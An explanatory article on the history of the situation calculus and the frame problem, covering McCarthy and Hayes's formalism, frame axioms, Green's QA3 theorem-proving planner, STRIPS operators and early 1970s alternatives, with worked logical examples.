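# The situation calculus and the frame problem

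## What was the situation calculus built to do?

The situation calculus is a way of writing facts about actions and change in formal logic. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, began it at Stanford University in 1963, and he and Patrick Hayes set it out in full in 1969. A user writes down some facts about the world at one instant, adds rules about what each action changes, and then tries to prove that a certain sequence of actions will reach a goal. The work also revealed the frame problem, which is the difficulty of saying concisely what an action leaves unchanged. Logicians worked on that problem for decades, and it led philosophers to ask more broadly how a mind finds what is relevant without examining everything it knows.

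### A program that takes advice

McCarthy wanted the calculus for a program called the Advice Taker. He first described the program in *Programs with Common Sense*, which he presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. The paper was published in 1959 and reissued as a Stanford memo in 1963. McCarthy wanted the program to do reasoning so elementary that people hardly notice doing it, while other researchers were writing programs that played chess or proved theorems, tasks that people find hard. His example was a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport and has a car in his garage.

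The Advice Taker would hold a list of premises in a formal language and draw immediate conclusions from them. Some conclusions would be statements, which it could use as further premises. Others would be commands, which it would carry out. So the program would decide what to do by deducing, from the facts it was given, that an action would achieve its goal.

The name Advice Taker came from McCarthy's hope that a user could change what the program does by telling it facts. To change what an ordinary program does, a programmer has to find the relevant instructions and rewrite them. McCarthy and Minsky, then colleagues at MIT, described the Advice Taker in a progress report as a system for instructing a computer in declarative sentences as well as imperative ones. If a bus also runs to the airport, the user should only have to state that fact, and the program should work out which new plans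 the bus makes possible. In *Elaboration Tolerance* (2003), McCarthy named this property, calling a formalism elaboration tolerant to the extent that one can conveniently modify a set of facts to allow for new phenomena or changed circumstances. He thought that natural language has a good deal of elaboration tolerance, at least for users with human background knowledge, and that AI programs still had far too little.

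None of this could work without a language for the facts, which McCarthy set out to provide in *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws* (1963), a short Stanford memo. He observed that mathematicians had formal theories for the most important fields of mathematics, but nobody had one for everyday reasoning about means and ends. He wanted to state general facts about causes and actions as axioms. Together with the facts of a particular case, these axioms should logically imply that a certain person can achieve a certain goal by certain actions. The description of the case should contain roughly what a person could be expected to know when deciding what to do, which rules out a complete physical description.

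### What to represent, and how to search it

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, divided intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part represents the world so that the solution to a problem follows from the facts represented. The heuristic part is the mechanism that uses this information to find the solution and decide what to do. They judged that most AI research until then had gone into the heuristic part, and they devoted their paper entirely to the epistemological part.

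They illustrated the division with two imaginary programs. The "reasoning program" searches for a course of action that it can prove will solve its problem, and acts when it finds one. It needs both parts, because it must have enough information and also search well enough to find the proof. The "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me", checks proofs instead of searching for them. A human experimenter gives it a proof step by step, and it acts once it has verified a proof that it should. It needs only the epistemological part. If no correct proof exists, the stated facts are inadequate, and better search would not help.

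McCarthy and Hayes called a representation epistemologically adequate if people can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have, such as that John is at home. They used a gas to show how a representation can fall short of this. In theory, the state of a gas consists of the position and velocity of every molecule, and physicists derive general laws from that picture. But nobody measures the individual molecules, and people know only the pressure and temperature of a particular gas. Similarly, one might model a person as a machine with a vast number of internal states, but we never know anyone well enough to list them.

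McCarthy and Hayes also considered producing intelligence without understanding it, by simulating natural selection and letting programs mutate in a demanding environment. This had had no substantial success, though they allowed that it might. They thought it dangerous, because a program "intelligent in a way its designer did not understand might get out of control," but they did not develop the point. They found trying to understand intelligence more congenial and expected it to succeed sooner.

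### The logic that the calculus uses

A predicate is a symbol for a property or a relation. In portable(Box) the predicate attributes a property to one object, and in on(Monkey, Box) it relates two. A function builds a name out of other names, so that under(Bananas) is a name for the place beneath the bananas. The sign ∧ means "and". An implication, written A → B, means "if A then B", and it is false only when A is true and B is false. The quantifier ∀x means "for every x", as in

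∀x (box(x) → portable(x))

which reads "every box is portable". The formulas below leave out their opening quantifiers, as logicians often do, and hold for all values of the lower-case letters that stand for people, things, places and situations.

A model of a set of sentences is any choice of objects and relations, real or imaginary, that makes all the sentences true. A sentence is a logical consequence of some premises if it is true in every model of those premises. For example, "B is portable" is a logical consequence of "every box is portable" and "B is a box", but "B is brown" is not, because the premises have a model in which B is green.

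McCarthy and Hayes's stated aim was to give a method for constructing a sentence that is true in all models of certain axioms if and only if a given strategy achieves a given goal. A proof of that sentence is a strong guarantee because it covers every way the world could be that fits the axioms. It covers only those cases, so a false axiom can make it worthless. A single model of the axioms in which the strategy fails rules out a proof, however silly that model may seem to a person.

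### Situations, fluents and results

Ordinary logic has no built-in way to represent time. If at(Monkey, Corner) is a premise, it remains one after the monkey has walked away. The situation calculus deals with this by giving every fact that can change an extra argument for the situation in which it holds.

McCarthy and Hayes defined a situation as "the complete state of the universe at an instant of time". Nobody can describe a situation completely, so one only states some facts about it and deduces more from them. A situation need never occur. In McCarthy and Hayes's example, Mr. Smith has been offered $250 for his car. He is not going to accept, so much about the situation in which he sells remains undetermined, including his state of mind, but he can work out enough about it to decide against selling. Two courses of action may lead to different situations at the same moment, so the time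 is stated as a fact about a situation, as in time(s).

A fluent is a property or quantity whose value can differ from one situation to another. McCarthy took the word from Newton, who used it for physical quantities that depend on time. Formally, a fluent is a function that takes a situation as an argument. The fluent raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s, while height(b, s) gives a number. Anything written without a situation argument has the same value in every situation.

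Actions enter through a function called result. In the 1969 paper it has three arguments, and result(p, a, s) is the situation that follows when person p does action a in situation s. Where only one agent matters, the shorter form result(a, s) is enough. McCarthy and Hayes illustrated it with a rule about opening a safe x with a key k, which amounts to this:

at(p, x, s) ∧ has(p, k, s) ∧ fits(k, x) → open(x, result(p, opens(x, k), s))

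This formula means that if, in situation s, a person p is at the safe x and has a key k that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p opens it with that key. A formula that describes what an action changes is called an effect axiom. The conditions for success are on the left of the arrow, and the effect is on the right. The predicate fits has no situation argument, so in this theory a key that fits a safe fits it in every situation.

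Suppose Ann has the key K in the starting situation S0, K fits the safe, and Ann is at the safe. All three conditions then hold when these names replace the letters. The program can then conclude that the safe is open in result(Ann, opens(Safe, K), S0), which proves that a one-step plan works.

For a longer plan, one puts the situation that results from the first action in the place where the second action starts. McCarthy and Hayes wrote a plan for a hungry monkey as three instructions: move the box under the bananas, climb onto the box, reach for the bananas. As a single term, with the monkey left out because it is the only agent, the plan becomes

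result(reach-for(Bananas), result(climb(Box), result(move(Box, under(Bananas)), S0)))

which one reads from the inside outwards. The term names the situation at the end of the plan. To show that the plan succeeds, the program has to prove that the monkey has the bananas in that situation.

The 1969 paper went beyond fixed sequences of actions to strategies that repeat a step until a condition holds. In one example, John walks 17 blocks south, turns right and keeps walking until he reaches Chestnut Street. McCarthy and Hayes showed how to turn this strategy into a sentence of logic whose proof would establish that the walk ends and that it brings John home from his office. The proof needs facts about geography as well as walking, including that Chestnut Street is a finite number of blocks away.

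McCarthy and Hayes also asked what happens when the agent lacks knowledge. A combination safe needs no key and opens for anyone who dials the right combination, but a person who does not know the combination cannot use the plan "dial the combination". They therefore distinguished the safe's combination from the person's idea of the combination. A person can always act on his own idea, and if it equals the real combination, one can prove the safe will open. They admitted that this device was ad hoc.

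McCarthy and Hayes were also not entirely content with result itself, because an action that nobody is going to take does not lead to one definite situation. For example, a person who is asked how he would feel tonight if he challenged an acquaintance to a duel tomorrow may reply that it depends on what could have made him do such a thing. They concluded that result has a value only within some representation of the world, and they called this a blemish.

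### The monkey and the bananas

The monkey had already appeared in the 1963 memo, where McCarthy worked the example through in an older notation. A bunch of bananas hangs from the ceiling, too high for the monkey to reach, and there is a box in the corner of the room. The memo has situations and fluents but no result function. It uses two operators instead. The expression cause(π) is true in a situation if that situation will lead to a later one in which π holds, and can(p, π) is true if person p can make π hold. An action counts as a fluent too, true in the situations in which somebody performs it. McCarthy gave seven premises, which amount to these:

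- H1. place(u) → can(monkey, move(monkey, box, u))
- H2. move(p, v, u) → cause(at(v, u))
- H3. can(monkey, climbs(monkey, box))
- H4. at(v, u) ∧ climbs(p, v) → cause(on(p, v) ∧ at(v, u))
- H5. place(under(bananas))
- H6. on(monkey, box) ∧ at(box, under(bananas)) → can(monkey, reach(monkey, bananas))
- H7. reach(p, x) → cause(has(p, x))

The space under the bananas is a place (H5), and the monkey can move the box to any place (H1), so it can move the box there. Moving a thing to a place causes it to be there (H2). Hence the monkey can cause the box to be under the bananas. From H3 and H4 it follows that, once the box is there, the monkey can cause a situation in which the box is under the bananas and the monkey is on the box. From H6 and H7 it follows that in such a situation the monkey can cause itself to have the bananas. McCarthy had already proved a theorem for joining steps of this kind,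 and with it he obtained

can(monkey, cause(can(monkey, cause(can(monkey, cause(has(monkey, bananas)))))))

He then used one more operator, canult, for what a person can ultimately bring about, and reduced this to canult(monkey, has(monkey, bananas)), which means that the monkey can ultimately get the bananas. Unlike the nested result term, this conclusion does not include the actions in the plan, so a reader who wants them has to go back through the proof. McCarthy and Hayes gave compactness and transparency as one advantage of result over can.

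*The Monkey and the Bananas* (1972), a short note in the Stanford laboratory's files, states the same puzzle in terms of *result*, which makes the proof easy to follow. S1, S2 and S3 are the situations after the first, second and third actions. The axiom for moving implies that the box is under the bananas in S1, the axiom for climbing that the monkey is on the box in S2, and the axiom for reaching that the monkey has the bananas in S3. The note's list of facts is not quite sufficient, because the axiom for moving requires the space under the bananas to be a place in the room, and the list omits this. Human readers supply the missing fact without noticing, but a program that works by deduction cannot complete the proof unless the fact is stated.

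Programs could also do the searching, at least on puzzles of this size. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, reported that a program called QA3 had solved the monkey puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi by proving theorems.

In both versions, the proof depends on the climbing axiom including a fact that has little to do with climbing, which is that the object climbed stays where it was. In H4, McCarthy wrote that if a thing is at place u when someone climbs it, then afterwards the climber is on it and the thing is still at u. Likewise, under the 1972 axiom, if the box is at x before the monkey climbs it, the box is at x in the resulting situation.

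Without that addition the proof fails. The monkey gets the bananas only if it is on the box and the box is under the bananas in the same situation. The axiom for moving gives the box's position in S1, but a shortened axiom for climbing would give only the monkey's position in S2. The premises would then all be true in a model where the box slides back to the corner as the monkey climbs it, leaving the bananas out of reach. The goal is false in that model, so it does not follow from the premises.

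McCarthy did not remark on the extra clause in 1963. He had added a condition about what stays the same, by hand, to an axiom about an effect. One such clause was enough because the plan has only three steps, and the box's position is the only changeable fact that must remain true through an action that does not cause it.

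## How did the 1969 paper run into the frame problem?

In their 1969 paper, McCarthy and Hayes again had to add a condition by hand about what stays the same, and this time they remarked on it. They came upon the difficulty while working out how to express that a person needs certain knowledge to carry out a plan. After discussing the combination safe, they took a telephone call as another example. They wanted to prove that if one person looks up another's number in the telephone book and dials it, the two will then be in conversation.

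### The telephone call

With the names Ann and Bob put in for the caller and the person she calls, the premises amount to these:

- T1. has(Ann, Phone-book, S0)
- T2. listed(Bob, Phone-book, S0)
- T3. has(p, Phone-book, s) ∧ listed(q, Phone-book, s) → idea-of-phone-number(p, q, result(p, lookup(q, Phone-book), s)) = phone-number(q)
- T4. at(q, home(q), s) ∧ has(p, x, s) ∧ telephone(x) → in-conversation(p, q, result(p, dial(phone-number(q)), s))
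- T5. at(Bob, home(Bob), S0)
- T6. telephone(Telephone)
- T7. has(Ann, Telephone, S0)

T3 means that anyone who has the book and looks up a listed person will then have the right idea of that person's number. T4 means that if q is at home and p has a telephone, p and q will be in conversation after p dials q's number.

Let S1 be the situation after Ann has looked up the number. T1, T2 and T3 imply that her idea of Bob's number is correct in S1, so if she dials the number she has in mind, she dials his. Applying T4 to S1 also requires that Bob is at home in S1, that Ann has her telephone in S1, and that it is a telephone. Only the last carries over to S1, because the predicate telephone has no situation argument. T5 and T7 establish the other two only for S0. The premises don't rule out that Bob goes out, or that Ann's telephone disappears, while she looks up the number.

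The proof needs the look-up, and therefore S1, because Ann does not know Bob's number in S0. T4 applies to S0 and implies that she would reach Bob if she dialled his number straight away, but McCarthy and Hayes did not count that as a strategy she could carry out without knowing the number. The plan includes the look-up only so that she learns it. Although the look-up moves nothing and affects nobody else, the program can no longer prove where Bob is afterwards.

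McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by rewriting T3. With r as an abbreviation for result(p, lookup(q, Phone-book), s), the new version amounts to this:

has(p, Phone-book, s) ∧ listed(q, Phone-book, s) ∧ at(q, y, s) ∧ has(p, x, s) → idea-of-phone-number(p, q, r) = phone-number(q) ∧ at(q, y, r) ∧ has(p, x, r)

With these additions, when p looks up a person's number, that person stays where he was and p keeps whatever p had. Both missing facts about S1 then follow, and so does the conclusion that the conversation takes place. McCarthy and Hayes called the additions "quite ad hoc" and promised to return to the matter.

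The patch works for this plan but fails if the plan changes slightly. Suppose Ann looks up Bob's number, then Carol's, and then dials Bob's. The new axiom, applied to the second look-up, implies that Carol stays where she was and that Ann still has her telephone. It does not imply that Bob is still at home, or that Ann remembers his number, since her idea of the number is a fluent too. Restoring the proof would require adding two more conditions.

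### Painting and moving a block

A smaller example makes it possible to prove that the wanted conclusion really does not follow, which is more than failing to find a proof. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Block A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The effect axioms and the starting facts are:

- B1. colour(x, c, result(paint(x, c), s))
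- B2. position(x, p, result(move(x, p), s))
- B3. colour(A, Red, S0)
- B4. position(A, House, S0)

Let S1 be the situation after the painting and S2 the situation after the move. Everyone would expect a blue block in the garden in S2. B2 implies that the block is in the garden, but the premises do not imply that it is blue. Suppose a world is like ours except that any block turns green when someone moves it. Painting a block blue still makes it blue there, and moving it to the garden still puts it in the garden, so B1 and B2 are true. B3 and B4 are also true. But the block is green in S2, so this world is a model of the premises in which the conclusion is false.

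Logic does not help here because result is a function like any other. Hayes later pointed out that s and result(a, s) are simply different entities. Ann's height implies nothing about whether her mother is tall, and the block's colour in S1 likewise implies nothing about its colour in result(move(A, Garden), S1). A reader sees one block at two moments, but the axioms do not contain this connection. The situation argument keeps "the monkey is in the corner" from remaining true after the monkey has left, but it also keeps every other fact from carrying over, including those that the monkey's departure did not affect.

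The obvious remedy is to state what each action leaves alone:

- F1. colour(x, c, s) → colour(x, c, result(move(x, p), s))
- F2. position(x, p, s) → position(x, p, result(paint(x, c), s))

Formulas like these are called frame axioms. B1 implies that the block is blue in S1, and F1 then implies that it is still blue in S2. The world in which moved blocks turn green is no longer a model, since F1 is false in it. This plan does not need F2, because the move gives the block a new position, but proving that the block is still in the house in S1, while the paint dries, does.

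F1 and F2 cover only the block that someone paints or moves. In *The Frame Problem Today*, McCarthy (1987) listed what else a user has to state if there is a second block: moving one block does not change the colour or position of any other, and neither does painting one. So each of the two actions needs a frame axiom for each of the two fluents, even where the action changes that fluent for the block being moved or painted.

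Frame axioms are also easily false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of moving an object into a pot of paint. Suppose a user adds an axiom that whatever goes into the pot of blue paint comes out blue. F1 still implies that a red block stays red when someone moves it there. If the user has also stated that nothing has two colours at once, the premises now contradict each other. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction, and a new premise can never cancel an old conclusion, so the user has to find F1 and rewrite it. McCarthy had designed the Advice Taker so that a user could avoid this kind of work.

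### How many frame axioms?

Returning to the telephone example, McCarthy and Hayes observed that a longer sequence of actions would require many conditions of this sort. With n actions and m fluents, they wrote, one "might have to write down mn such conditions". They called this the frame problem. Because the name now also covers a wider philosophical question, it helps to call their difficulty the logical frame problem. It is the problem of stating in logic what actions leave unchanged without a separate frame axiom for nearly every pair of action and fluent.

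A household robot with 20 kinds of action and 50 fluents has 1,000 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes two fluents, 40 pairs need effect axioms, and the user has to write frame axioms for the other 960 to state that nothing changes. Some of the 40 also need a frame axiom for the objects that the action does not affect. Adding an action may require 50 more frame axioms, and adding a fluent may require 20. With 200 actions and 500 fluents, there are 100,000 pairs but only 400 effects, at two per action.

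The actions and fluents counted here are kinds, so one frame axiom covers every block and every colour, and adding blocks does not make the list longer. The number mn is also an upper limit, and someone with one short plan can get by with a few axioms, as McCarthy did with the monkey. But he wanted a general store of common sense that would serve for plans nobody had thought of yet. In 1987 he called it unreasonable and even infeasible to write down all the axioms for such a store, and he thought human performance shows they must be unnecessary. People are not conscious of knowing large numbers of frame facts, and they do not recite them when they tell someone what an action does.

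### Frames of fluents

McCarthy and Hayes had three ideas for solving the problem but didn't fully work out any of them. One was to attach fluents to what they called a frame. A user would describe an action by naming the fluents it changes, and all the others attached to the frame would be presumed to stay the same.

They took the model for this from programming. In ALGOL, a programming language of the period, the assignment statement x := 5 gives the variable x the value 5, and every other variable keeps its value without the programmer having to mention it. McCarthy and Hayes wrote the action of going from x to y as

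location(p) := tryfor(y, x)

where tryfor(y, x) equals y if p gets there and x if something bars the way. They could have written location(p) := y, but p may be unable to go to y, and then nobody could execute the instruction. That p's hair colour and bank balance remain the same follows from the way assignment works, so no frame axioms are necessary. The robot with 20 actions would need about 20 such descriptions.

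McCarthy and Hayes themselves pointed out a weakness in the idea. Some components of a situation change independently in some circumstances but not in others. For example, the monkey's position does not usually depend on the box's, but if the monkey is sitting on the box, whoever moves the box moves the monkey too. A description that assigns a new value only to the box's position would wrongly leave the monkey's position unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes suggested that ALGOL's block structure, which nests one part of a program inside another, might help, but they did not develop the suggestion. In 1987 McCarthy granted that frames reduce the number of axioms to the number of actions, but he still found the notation too rigid to be a plausible model of human knowledge or to suit a common-sense database that keeps growing.

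The frame problem takes its name from this proposal. McCarthy explained that the word came from the co-ordinate frame of geometry, the fixed axes used to give the positions of things. He added that some people had begun to call it the "persistence problem" and that this might have been a better name. In the 1970s, Marvin Minsky introduced a different kind of frame, a data structure that holds what a person expects of a familiar kind of situation, such as a birthday party.

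### What normally happens

McCarthy and Hayes developed another idea mainly for a neighbouring difficulty. Even the repaired telephone axioms are false as they stand, because looking up a number and dialling it does not always put people in conversation. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven ways in which it could go wrong:

1. Someone has torn out the page with Bob's number.
2. Ann is blind.
3. Someone has deliberately inked out the number.
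4. The telephone company printed the entry incorrectly.
5. Bob got his telephone only recently.
6. The telephone system is out of order.
7. Bob is suddenly incapacitated.

One could add a condition to the axioms to exclude each of these, but people can always think of more mishaps, so the list would never be complete. Later writers treated this as a separate problem, which they called the qualification problem. It concerns the conditions that must hold for an action to succeed, whereas the frame problem concerns what stays the same after the action has succeeded.

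McCarthy and Hayes proposed adding three operators to the language: normally, consistent and probably. Instead of T4, a user would write that if q is at home, then normally p and q are in conversation after p dials q's number. The program may add consistent(Φ) to its list of sentences if Φ is consistent with the sentences already there. It may infer probably(Φ) from normally(Φ) and consistent(Φ). So it can infer that Ann will probably reach Bob, as long as its sentences do not rule out the conversation. If they include the fact that the telephone system is kaput and the rule that nobody gets through on a kaput system, the conversation is not consistent with them and the program cannot make the inference. The user does not have to foresee the breakdown when writing the sentence about what normally happens.

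McCarthy and Hayes added that the same approach might deal with much of what had led them to propose frames, but they gave no formula for this. Presumably a user would write that a person who has a telephone normally still has it after doing something else, and would let the program look for evidence to the contrary.

McCarthy and Hayes stated some of the scheme's difficulties. No general procedure can decide whether a sentence of this logic is consistent with others, so they suggested settling for whatever a particular proof procedure can show to be consistent. They also expected that a program would sometimes infer both that something is probably true and that it is probably false, and should then look for a contradiction among its sentences. One of their rules also seems too permissive. It lets the program call a conclusion probable if it follows from any number of premises that are each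 probable. But a hundred independent premises that are each 99 per cent certain are all true together only about 37 per cent of the time. McCarthy and Hayes did not want to attach a numerical probability to every sentence, because people do not ordinarily have the information to do so. They warned that their ideas were very tentative and might prove useless, though some formalism would have to do the job. About a decade later, logicians began to build logics in which a conclusion can be withdrawn as new facts come in.

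### Carry everything over, then repair

McCarthy and Hayes mentioned the remaining idea briefly and returned to it at the end of the paper, in a short passage on counterfactuals, or statements about what would have happened if something had been different. They had found a use for the theory of counterfactuals in the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's book *Hypothetical Reasoning* (1964). Someone who supposes something false has to give up some other beliefs to restore consistency, and Rescher's theory provides a way to do this.

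For actions, the program would assume that every fluent that held before the action still holds after it, and then add the action's effects. The result will often be inconsistent. If someone paints a red block blue, the program's description will include both the block's old color, red, and its new color, blue. Rescher's method would remove the inconsistency and also produce a list of the fluents that changed.

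It is not always as clear as it is with the block which sentence has to go. Suppose again that the monkey is sitting on the box in the corner, and someone moves the box to the middle of the room. The sentences carried over include that the monkey is on the box and that the monkey is in the corner, which can no longer both be true. The program can restore consistency by giving up either sentence alone. Most people would say that the monkey moved with the box, but they are drawing on what they know about boxes and monkeys, and consistency alone does not favour that answer. McCarthy and Hayes stated that they had not investigated the approach in detail.

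### What frame axioms cost a working program

In the same year Green was finding out what happens when a program has to use frame axioms and not merely store them. He worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where his theorem prover QA3 made plans for a mobile robot. Green would ask QA3 to prove that there is a situation in which the goal holds. QA3 began by assuming that there is none and drew consequences until it reached a contradiction. Green attached a placeholder for the situation to the opening assumption, and in the course of the proof QA3 filled it in with actions. If an object was at B, and there were axioms for pushing it from B to C and from C to D, the placeholder ended up as

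result(push(Object, C, D), result(push(Object, B, C), S0))

which is the plan.

Puzzles suited this method. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Green described the whole three-disc puzzle with a single fluent, on(x, y, z, s), where x, y and z are the stacks on the three pegs. An axiom for moving a disc between two pegs repeats the third stack unchanged. QA3 solved the puzzle easily from 13 axioms. It generated 98 intermediate formulas and kept 25, 12 of which were not part of the proof. Frame information is easy to include when a complete description of the world has three parts, but the robot's surroundings had far more.

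Green met the frame problem in an example much like the telephone call. A robot has to get from A to C but knows only the way to B, where it can ask for directions. The axiom for asking must imply that the robot then has a path to C. It must also imply that the robot is still at B, because otherwise the robot cannot prove that it can set out from there. Green concluded more generally that if a condition depends on the situation, it has to be proved for each situation in which someone wants to know whether it holds. If a solution requires many such conditions at each step, he wrote, the theorem prover "will take a long time to find the solution".

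Even a complete set of frame axioms would leave the program with a lot of work. To show that Ann still has her telephone after ten actions, the program has to apply a frame axiom ten times. In a world with 50 fluents, a ten-step plan involves 500 facts of this kind, and the program has to search without information about which of them will matter.

Green had some ways to ease this burden. The robot was a cart with a camera and no arms, so it could only push things. He gave it an axiom that an object stays where it is when the robot pushes a different object. Checking whether two objects are the same can be needed very often, so he let a separate, faster routine do it outside the proof. He admitted that the axiom is not always true, since the pushed object may bump into another one. He proposed that the robot push, back up, look, and make a new plan based on where things actually were. This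 allowed him to choose simpler, less accurate axioms, which he noted can lead to shorter proofs, though checking the world does not necessarily make it easier to find a proof from a given set of axioms.

A year later the robot group gave up on the approach. Raphael (1970), in *Research and Applications*, SRI's report on the project, judged planning with QA3 mathematically elegant but "extremely inefficient in all but the most trivial situations". He blamed this mainly on the frame problem. In the abstract of *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables* (1970), the first disadvantage he listed was that the program had to re-establish all the unchanged and irrelevant properties of the world after every action. But he also blamed QA3's failure to separate making a plan from carrying it out, and the fact that its speed depended heavily on how the user encoded the problem, so his verdict doesn't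 show how much of the inefficiency came from frame axioms alone. He had no remedy in logic to offer. In *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems* (1970), he sketched the approaches that people were pursuing and invited readers to suggest improvements. For its next robot system SRI chose STRIPS, a planner that used a theorem prover only as a subroutine.

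## How did the planning programs of the 1970s cope?

STRIPS needed no frame axioms because it never had to prove that an old fact was still true. It described the world with a list of formulas. To predict an action's effects, it copied the list, removed the formulas the action might make false, and added the ones the action would make true. All the other formulas stayed on the list.

Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described this design in *STRIPS* while SRI was still writing the program. They objected that Green's planner was very inefficient because it combined the search for a sequence of actions with the search for proofs about a single situation. They thought its need for frame axioms was an even more serious drawback.

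The team called its robot cart Shakey because the camera shook when it moved. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, recalled that they had no theory of default reasoning to use and did not invent one. They wanted a planner that worked, so they kept logic for describing each situation but handled the change from one situation to the next outside logic.

### One move in the blocks world

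STRIPS (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes each kind of action with an operator. An operator has preconditions, which must follow from the current description of the world before the program may apply it. It also has a delete list of formulas that might no longer be true after the action, and an add list of formulas that become true. In Fikes and Nilsson's example of pushing an object from m to n, the preconditions are that the robot and the object are both at m. The program deletes these two facts and adds that both are at n.

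The blocks world, a table with a few toy blocks on it, is a convenient place to try this out. Block A is on B, B is on C, and C and D are on the table. A block is clear if nothing is on it. An operator for moving block x from block y to block z could be:

- Preconditions: on(x, y), clear(x), clear(z)
- Delete list: on(x, y), clear(z)
- Add list: on(x, z), clear(y)

Moves to and from the table need slightly different lists, since the table always has room. The starting description is

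on(A, B), on(B, C), on(C, Table), on(D, Table), clear(A), clear(D)

Suppose the program considers moving A from B to D. The preconditions become on(A, B), clear(A) and clear(D), and all three are in the description. The program deletes on(A, B) and clear(D), then adds on(A, D) and clear(B). The new description is

on(B, C), on(C, Table), on(D, Table), clear(A), on(A, D), clear(B)

The first four formulas come from the old description. They have no situation argument, because the list describes one situation and the program makes a new list for the next one. So nothing has to connect "B is on C" before the move with "B is on C" after it.

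In the situation calculus, the same move needs effect axioms for the changes, a frame axiom that blocks other than x stay where they are, and another that clear blocks other than z stay clear. If the blocks also have colours, weights and owners, the move needs three more frame axioms, while the STRIPS operator stays the same. The household robot with 20 kinds of action and 50 fluents needed at least 960 frame axioms. With STRIPS it needs 20 operators, whose lists cover 40 changes in total.

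The program also has less to do when it runs. After ten actions, a formula that none of them deleted is still there, whereas Green's planner would have to apply a frame axiom ten times. Nilsson and Fikes expected this to reduce the search drastically. They avoided most of the copying by recording what had changed.

McCarthy later showed that the whole procedure fits into one axiom. In McCarthy's *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* (1985), db(p, s) means that the proposition p is in the database for situation s. If the preconditions of action a hold in s, then

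db(p, result(a, s)) ↔ (db(p, s) ∧ ¬deleted(p, a, s)) ∨ add(p, a, s)

where ↔ means "if and only if", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". A proposition is in the new database exactly when the action adds it, or when it was there before and the action does not delete it. If the preconditions fail, the database stays the same. One axiom is enough for every fluent because p stands for any proposition. McCarthy started from the same four blocks and gave a plan of five moves that rebuilds the tower on top of D. From the axiom and the lists for moving a block, one can prove where every block ends up.

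### Finding a plan and following it

STRIPS still used a theorem prover, but only for questions about one description at a time. The prover first tried to prove the goal from the current description. If it failed, STRIPS used the unfinished proof to identify what was missing and looked for an operator whose add list would supply it. The preconditions of that operator then became a new goal. For example, if the robot is at a and the goal is that it be at b, the proof fails because the description doesn't include the fact that the robot is at b. The operator for going from m to b would add this fact, and its precondition is that the robot is at m. The prover can prove this with a in place of m, so the plan is to go from a to b.

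This way of choosing operators ignored their delete lists. As Fikes and Nilsson noted in their retrospective, an operator that supplies the missing fact may delete another fact that the unfinished proof relied on. The proof can then still fail.

The situation after one of Shakey's actions also often differed from the one the lists predicted, so SRI wrote a program to monitor the plan as Shakey carried it out. For each point in the plan, the program worked backwards from the goal to find the facts that had to be true for the remaining steps to succeed. After every action it checked whether the goal was already true, then whether the facts needed for the last step were true, then those for the last two steps, and so on. Shakey could skip a step that had become unnecessary or repeat one that had failed, and it made a new plan only if none of the checks succeeded. The monitor ignored most facts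 about the room because they did not matter to the plan, but it always treated the sensor readings as correct.

### Other devices from the same years

Raphael's survey, which appeared in a book in 1971, treated the frame problem as a difficulty in maintaining the right body of information at each stage of solving a problem. Hayes, in a survey published in 1973, was more concerned with what became of logic when programs tried to avoid frame axioms. He compared several devices, using toy bricks as an example. His axioms define one brick as above another if it is directly on it, or if it is on some brick that is above it:

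above(x, y, s) ↔ on(x, y, s) ∨ ∃z (on(x, z, s) ∧ above(z, y, s))

where ∃z means "there is a z such that". Suppose A is on B and B is on C, and someone moves A to D. The effect axiom implies that A is now on D, so A is above D. A frame axiom for bricks that nobody moves implies that B is still on C, so B is still above C. Facts about what is above what therefore need no frame axioms of their own, as long as the program can work out what is on what.

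One device was a more exact version of the frames in the 1969 paper. The user sorts the symbols of the language into blocks and states which blocks each action affects. A general rule lets the program carry over any sentence that has no symbol from an affected block. For the bricks, "on" and "above" would be in one block and "colour" in another, so the program could carry over every fact about colour after a move without a separate frame axiom. But the rule does not carry over the position of a brick on the far side of the table, because "on" is in the affected block.

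Hayes's other proposal was to use causal connection between events and things. If an event is not connected with a thing, the thing keeps its properties. Moving A from B to D is connected with A, B and D, but not with a brick in another tower, so that brick keeps all its properties. The user has to supply axioms about what is connected with what, including axioms from which the program can prove that two things are not connected.

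Both devices preserve ordinary logic's guarantee that adding a fact never cancels a conclusion, provided that the program has to prove that there is no connection. Letting the program assume there is none whenever it fails to find one would be easier, but would give up the guarantee. If a user then added that a string ties brick E to brick A, the program would have to withdraw its conclusion that E stays put when A moves.

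MICRO-PLANNER was a programming language developed at MIT from Carl Hewitt's more ambitious PLANNER. Terry Winograd used it for a program that discussed and moved simulated blocks. The program kept one database for the current situation, and a procedure that moved a block erased the old position and asserted the new one. A procedure could also be set to run whenever a certain kind of fact was erased, and to make any further changes. If a plan failed, the program undid its changes and tried something else. MICRO-PLANNER also allowed a procedure to proceed because an attempt to prove something had failed, so a new fact could cancel a conclusion. Entries in the database had no defined meaning apart from what the procedures did with them.

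STRIPS lies somewhere between these. Its formulas have their ordinary meaning within each description, and the prover's conclusions there have the usual guarantee. The guarantee does not extend to what users learn about actions. Suppose A has a chalk mark, and the program concludes that A will still have it after a move. If a user then discovers that moving a block rubs off the chalk, and adds the mark to the delete list, the program can no longer draw that conclusion. At the time, STRIPS also had no theory of when its editing would give true descriptions.

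Erik Sandewall, a Swedish computer scientist, tried in 1972 to put the assumption of no change into a logical rule. His rule amounts to this:

is(x, p, s) ∧ unless(ends(x, p, s)) → is(x, p, next(s))

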